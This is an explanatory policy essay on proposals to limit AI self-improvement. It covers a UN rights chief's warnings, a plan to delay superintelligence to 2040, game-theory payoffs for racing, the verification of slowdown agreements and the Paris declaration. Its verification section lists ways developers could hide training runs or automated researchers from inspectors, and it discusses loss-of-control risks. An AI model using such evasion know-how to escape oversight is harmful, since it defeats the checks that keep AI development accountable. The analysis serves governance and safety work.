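Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that AI needed urgent safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits, as Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*. A week later he published an open letter calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He argued that the few states with leading AI companies have a special duty to hold them to account. He said these states should require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and make companies examine the effects on human rights. He also wanted the United States and China to align their rules so that neither would weaken its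 own to compete.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, Türk also urged countries to press companies to immediately limit self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Brakel (2026) makes the same demand in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's response to the leaders' call. He welcomes the proposed institution as an excellent first step, but also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

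The institute had already organised a 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Daily Sabah quoted its co-founder Anthony Aguirre as saying that the companies' race to build such systems was "wildly out of step" with what the public wants and what scientists think is safe. The demand about self-improvement applies earlier, because it limits the research that might produce superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself.

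The scope of such a limit is unclear, because neither Brakel nor the UN's account of Türk's letter defines self-improvement. A limit would change nothing today under Anthropic's narrow definition, but it might cover much of what AI companies do every day under the Institute for Security and Technology's wider one. Regulators would need something more specific, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to run automated researchers, or a ban on training runs that AI systems start by themselves.

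In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed another limit, a red line under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A person could satisfy this rule by approving everything an AI proposes, which would limit nothing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* discusses the difficulty of deciding what counts as meaningful approval. Researchers at Western organisations and at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote the paper together, so at least some experts in China and the West can discuss limits in the same terms.

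Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for acting before there is proof. They warn that the chance to act could pass unnoticed. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they also argue that AI engineers can't say where the dangerous thresholds are, because they can't even predict a new system's specific abilities before running it. They say it might be feasible to stop just short of a dangerous threshold if people understood exactly how intelligence works, but nobody does.

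Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a good trend line isn't enough to locate the threshold. METR's measurements may show roughly when AI will manage month-long tasks, but not whether the danger begins with tasks of a week, a month or a year. However, a government can't use Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to decide when to start a halt. The argument would have applied just as well in 2016, when no AI system could do useful research. A halt then would have meant losing ten years of benefits when there was little to make safe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this loss is acceptable if the alternative is extinction. That may be so, but judging it still requires an estimate of how likely extinction is and whether a halt would prevent it.

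In the last section's table, an immediate halt is justified when the chance of danger is above 50 percent. The minimum probability falls to 33 percent if proof never comes in time, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and to about 3 percent if the loss is also ten times as large. But these figures assume the leading developers stop together. A halt in one country that prevents only a tenth of a loss of 100 isn't justified at any probability, which is why Brakel wants the verification hardware at the same time as the limit.

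Anyone who wants a limit should say when it would end. Türk and Brakel would lift it after researchers have made self-improvement safe, but nobody knows what that research would have to show. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI take over its own development if it "isn't clearly aligned". Tests can't yet establish that a system is aligned, so a limit with this condition could last a very long time. Supporters would say the limit should last that long if alignment turns out to be that hard.

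### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2028, the delay has to last 12 years. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 54 percent chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1 percent, the chance of lasting 12 years is 89 percent.

Cheating would probably get easier over the 12 years. The September paper uses an estimate that better software alone now halves the computing power needed for training about every four and a half months. Even if the plan slowed research so much that each halving took two years, a developer would need only a 64th as much computing power for the same result by the end. A project that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 1,600, which are much easier to hide. The plan would therefore have to restrict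 research on efficiency too, or inspectors would have to get much better at finding small projects.

A successful delay would also be hard to recognise, since each year without superintelligence or a catastrophe would persuade more people that the danger had never been real. A delay that collapsed after five years would still have given researchers five more years to work on safety. But if companies had kept buying chips in the meantime, AI progress could then be faster than if they had never slowed down.

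A 12-year delay needs more evidence than an emergency halt of a few months, because it is a greater burden and governments have to stay convinced that it is needed. Its value also depends on a forecast of when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If that wouldn't have happened before 2045, the world would bear years of inspections and restrictions and gain nothing until 2040. Such forecasts can shift by more than a year in a single update, as the AI Futures Project's own did in November. A plan with fixed reviews, say every two years, would depend less on the initial forecast, but each review would give governments a chance to leave.

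### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace their research or race. The table gives A's payoff, then B's, in made-up numbers where higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
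| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

Evidence of danger can change this. Suppose both developers come to believe that anyone who races has a 50 percent chance of losing control of their AI, in which case everyone gets 0. On average, winning the race is now worth 2 instead of 4, and if both race, each gets 0.5. Pacing together is worth 3, so neither developer wants to race if the other will pace. The decision now depends on trust, and A should pace if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will too.

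Anthropic seems to see the situation this way, since it expects to slow down if others verifiably do. With these numbers, pacing together is better than winning once the chance of losing control is above 25 percent. A developer that puts that chance at 5 percent will still want to race, however well its rivals behave. Public evidence about the danger therefore affects whether rivals will cooperate, in addition to informing decisions about when to act. Redacting such evidence may make cooperation harder, even if a company has good reasons to do so.

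Verification can make an agreement hold even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. In the original table, suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability d before it gives the cheater an advantage, and both sides then go back to racing. Cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 from complying if d is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss almost two thirds of violations and complying would still be the better choice. But if winning the race were worth 31 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than 93 percent. Anthropic calls the incentive to cheat "enormous", because whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead.

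An agreement to slow automated AI research is even harder to maintain with more participants. If five developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of complying, there is a 59 percent chance that they all do. A sensible agreement would therefore set out in advance how the others will respond to one violation, so that they don't all return to full speed at once.

### What verification would have to detect

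Anthropic distinguishes between detecting a violation and verifying that nobody is committing one, which is a higher standard. It thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for most weapons, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the chips that run them have many other uses. Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification is possible, but says such arrangements took decades to build. That treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so one missile was enough to prove a violation. An agreement to pace AI would still permit most uses of AI chips, so inspectors would have to work out what each company was using them for.

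| What a developer might hide | How inspectors could find it | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales | Many small sites |
| A training run on declared chips | Devices that record what the chips are doing | Chips without such devices |
| AI researchers at work in a data centre that also serves customers | Logs of internal use, checked on site | Falsified or incomplete logs |
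| A better training method | Interviews and whistleblowers | Methods that few people know about |

Automated AI researchers matter most for self-improvement, but a treaty about training runs might not cover them. From outside, a data centre running them looks much like one that answers customers' questions. The September paper's central estimate is that OpenAI could run 20 million of them. If a company with that capacity hid 1 percent of its chips from inspectors, it could run 200,000 in secret, although a shortage of computing power for experiments might limit what they achieved.

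The verification hardware that Brakel wants would address part of this. A device on or next to a chip might report how many chips are working together, or whether they are training a model or running one, without revealing the code. But governments don't have a complete system ready to use. Unless engineers can add it to existing chips, it will spread only as companies replace those chips.

Inspectors would also have to visit in person, which Brakel notes Amodei and Altman proposed in September. They could compare the logs with what employees tell them, but they would see valuable secrets, and an American company might refuse to admit a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese company an American one. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report because it could help rivals, and an international inspectorate would need the same kind of evidence. To protect secrets, inspectors could report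 only whether a company had complied, but other countries would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement without seeing the reasons.

False accusations are a danger too. Suppose inspectors check eight companies four times a year, and each check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly finding a violation. The chance of at least one false finding in a year is then 28 percent. The agreement wouldn't last long if a single finding ended it, so the members would need a second inspection and a way to appeal. Both take time, during which a company that really was cheating would keep its advantage.

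### Preparing without knowing the date

Most of these proposals seem to depend on when the danger will arrive, which nobody knows. Mengesha and colleagues rate government capabilities by how useful they are across many possible crises, and this approach offers a way around the problem. A government can ask which capabilities would help whether the danger arrives in 2027 or 2040, and how long each takes to build.

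Suppose a verification system takes three years to build and a government starts now. If AI crosses the dangerous threshold in 2027, the system won't be ready, although parts of it may be. If AI crosses it in 2030, the system will be ready just in time. If AI crosses it in 2040, the government will have paid for ten years of unneeded maintenance. If the government instead waits until forecasters agree that the danger is two years away, the system will be a year late, whatever the date.

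A way to shut down a training run quickly is useful against runaway research, a cyberattack or a stolen model, and has few side effects if nobody uses it. A procedure for convening states helps in any crisis that crosses borders. A system for verifying a slowdown is more specialised, but nothing else could easily replace it, and it takes so long to build that work on it should start early. A halt to automated research, by contrast, would put these capabilities to use, and its drawbacks would take full effect as soon as it began. Governments can prepare for a halt without forecasting when the danger will arrive, but to impose one they need to judge that the danger is probably near.

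Preparation can also go wrong. A government could use a shutdown system to favour one company or silence another, so before anyone builds the system, the government should decide who may order a shutdown. A plan written for the AI companies and data centres of 2026 may also be of little use by 2030 if nobody updates it.

### The Paris declaration and after

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the first agreement between governments and AI companies after these calls. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments among the signatories, including those of France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took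 part in the talks, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive test results. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This matters because many earlier rules covered only models on the market, while automated research happens inside the companies. The signatories also want to share warnings about serious incidents and about signs that serious harm may be coming. These warnings would cover some of the near misses that California's law leaves out.

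The declaration partly meets the demands of people who wanted to start by building the means to slow or limit research. Developers will have a way to stop, and outside evaluators may be able to see more. But there is no agreed system for checking that a rival has stopped, and no commitment to use the shutdown mechanisms in any particular situation. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power and shared limits on risk.

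The signatories mention the leaders' call for a body to convene states, but commit only to exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information would help. They set no capability threshold and don't specify who would declare that one had been crossed. They also leave out the limit on self-improvement that Türk and the Future of Life Institute had demanded in September. People who think the danger is close will find this far too little, while those who think it is distant can point out that the commitments would do little harm if the alarm is false.

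Three weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models. It had said in June that a step like this would achieve much less alone than jointly, and the pause applied to releases, not to research inside the company. The pause does not show whether rivals would join a pause in automated research, or whether anyone could check that they had.

The next attempt may come through the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers that same year.
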